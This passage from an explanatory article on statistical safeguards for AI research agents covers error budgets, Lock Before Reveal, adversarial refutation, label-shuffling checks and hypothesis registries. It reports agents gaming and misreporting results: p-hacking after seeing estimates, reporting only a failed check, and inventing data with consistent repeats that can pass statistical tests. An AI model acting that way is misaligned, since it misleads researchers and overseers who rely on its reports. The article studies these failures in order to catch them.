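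A simpler method is to tell the agent only whether its latest attempt beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues found that their agents lost no performance under this rule, and they calculated how much protection it gives. There are only about 14 million ways for an agent to reach its seventh improvement within 50 attempts. The error margin has to cover all of them, but it grows very slowly with the number of possibilities. With 5,000 validation examples, it rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, and a tighter calculation for classification tasks roughly halves it in the best cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar counting to agents that improve themselves against a benchmark, and divides an error budget among all possible decision histories.

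Randomised experiments allow another solution when data arrive in batches. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise which background variables it adjusted for, and saw the estimated effect each time. Of the analyses the models then chose to report, 11.1% gave false positives, compared with 7.5% of those they first proposed, before seeing any results.

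The researchers' alternative, Lock Before Reveal, makes the agent fix its analysis before it sees each batch. The agent must then use that analysis for the batch, and can apply what it learns only to later batches. The false positive rate fell to 6.8%, which is still above 5% but no worse than without any search, so the remaining excess must have a cause other than the search. The method also wastes less data than the split in the hospital example, because every observation counts towards the final estimate. Its confidence intervals were 17–19% narrower than those from an approach that used the first three of ten batches only for searching. The guarantee relies on random assignment with known probabilities, so it doesn't extend to observational data.

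### Trying to break a finding

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, doubt that more analysis of existing data can settle a scientific question. They think an agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset mostly produces more plausible explanations, and that only new experiments can rule them out.

They illustrate this with two agents that analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every 10 extra units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported no evidence of an association (p = 0.855).

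The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. Converted to the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second result is inconclusive rather than contradictory. Many of the differences between the analyses also came from the prompts, which told the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, smoking and other factors, and the second to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The example shows how easily a user can obtain either headline.

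Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent draws from observational data should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to break the conclusion, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack it. This was always too much work for human researchers to do routinely, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily. Until someone has tested the claim experimentally, readers should treat it as a hypothesis. Even POPPER falls short of this standard, because so far it has only analysed existing databases.

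An agent trying to refute a finding should also count its tests honestly. A true finding with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks has only a 36% chance of passing them all. An agent told to refute a claim can report only the check that failed, which is p-hacking in the opposite direction. It should therefore list its checks in advance, say which failures would refute the claim, and report the checks that the claim passed.

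Such an attack will weaken most findings rather than confirm or refute them. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a rule for this case. When the evidence for a claim is weak, the agent that writes the paper must narrow or remove the claim, and the agent that plans experiments receives a task to test it properly. The system also labels each result by how far its evidence has progressed, from a completed run to a pilot signal to an audited claim. Under this scheme, Agon's five-episode robot trial would have remained a pilot signal.

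In one Sibyl project, a method for altering training images looked promising in a pilot, but Sibyl blocked any general claim because the larger experiments were missing. In another, a draft scored well for its writing although the project contained duplicate result files and lacked an essential control. Wang and colleagues searched the records for cases in which a warning had clearly changed what the system did later. They found eight, and the change usually came one round after the warning and never more than three rounds after. They don't report how many warnings had no effect or claim that Sibyl produces fewer false findings than other systems.

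### Checks and the errors they catch

Several simple checks need little theory:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the labels and rerun everything | Leaks that the code creates, and the gain from picking the best run | Leaks already present in the data |
| Give the agent data with no effect | An agent that finds something whatever the data | A bug specific to the real dataset |
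| Repeat with new random seeds | A lucky run | Luck in the choice of test examples |
| Test on fresh data | A result fitted to one dataset | A measurement error that affects the new data too |
| Read the raw logs | Discarded runs, missing experiments, invented numbers | Anything the logging software didn't record |
| Investigate perfect scores | Leaked answers and broken scoring code | Errors that produce believable scores |

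Shuffling works only if the agent repeats the whole search. Suppose it tried 50 models and kept the best. It should shuffle the labels, try all 50 again and record the top score, and do this 99 times. If the real result beats all 99 top scores, the p-value is 0.01, which already accounts for the 50 attempts. Shuffling only the final model's predictions would not account for them. The test also fails to detect a data column that was copied from the labels. Shuffling the labels breaks their match with that column, so accuracy falls to chance and the analysis looks sound.

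Rerunning the comparison with new seeds is usually the check that takes the least compute. If a new method is no better than the old one, it has about a 3% chance of winning all five of five new comparisons. The agent must choose the number of comparisons beforehand, since otherwise it can keep running them until it gets a winning streak.

Bertran and colleagues had a fresh agent rebuild each result from a short description, a check that would be hard to carry out with people. It exposed all the overfitted results and wrongly flagged only 6 of the other 64. However, most of the overfitting in that experiment was blatant, so the check may be less sensitive to a gain of a point or two from picking a lucky run.

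Logs are more useful if they are organised around hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system with a registry that records every hypothesis, the agent's degree of belief in it, and each change. For example, a reader can see that the agent's belief in one idea fell from 0.50 to 0.14 after the agent refuted it. Weaker models used the registry less reliably. GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open on average. Readers counting tests need to know about such abandoned hypotheses.

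### What no correction can repair

Statistical corrections assume that each test measures what the researcher thinks it does. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a relationship that did not exist. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the choice of test. The same project trained an agent on artificial problems with known answers, which supplies some of the feedback that Goodfire found missing from research work, but open research questions have no known answers to check against.

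Experimental design can go wrong in the same way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, describes an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a setting at once, then credits the improvement to the method. The difference may be real and highly significant, but the experiment can't show what caused it.

Bugs can make a correction counterproductive. Sargsyan warns that code which trains on validation data produces artificially low p-values that no correction can fix. Multiplying e-values makes the problem worse. A leak that yields a p-value of 10⁻¹² gives an e-value of 500,000, which immediately pushes the product past the threshold of 20. The procedure then stops, so the later tests that might have revealed the error never run. An agent should be as suspicious of an enormous e-value from a single test as it would be of a perfect score, and look for a bug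 before counting it.

Invented data are even harder to detect, because an agent that makes up one set of results can also make up consistent repetitions, and the numbers may then pass every statistical test. Someone has to trace the numbers to a run that took place, using records the agent couldn't edit, and open the files, which Agon's auditor failed to do.
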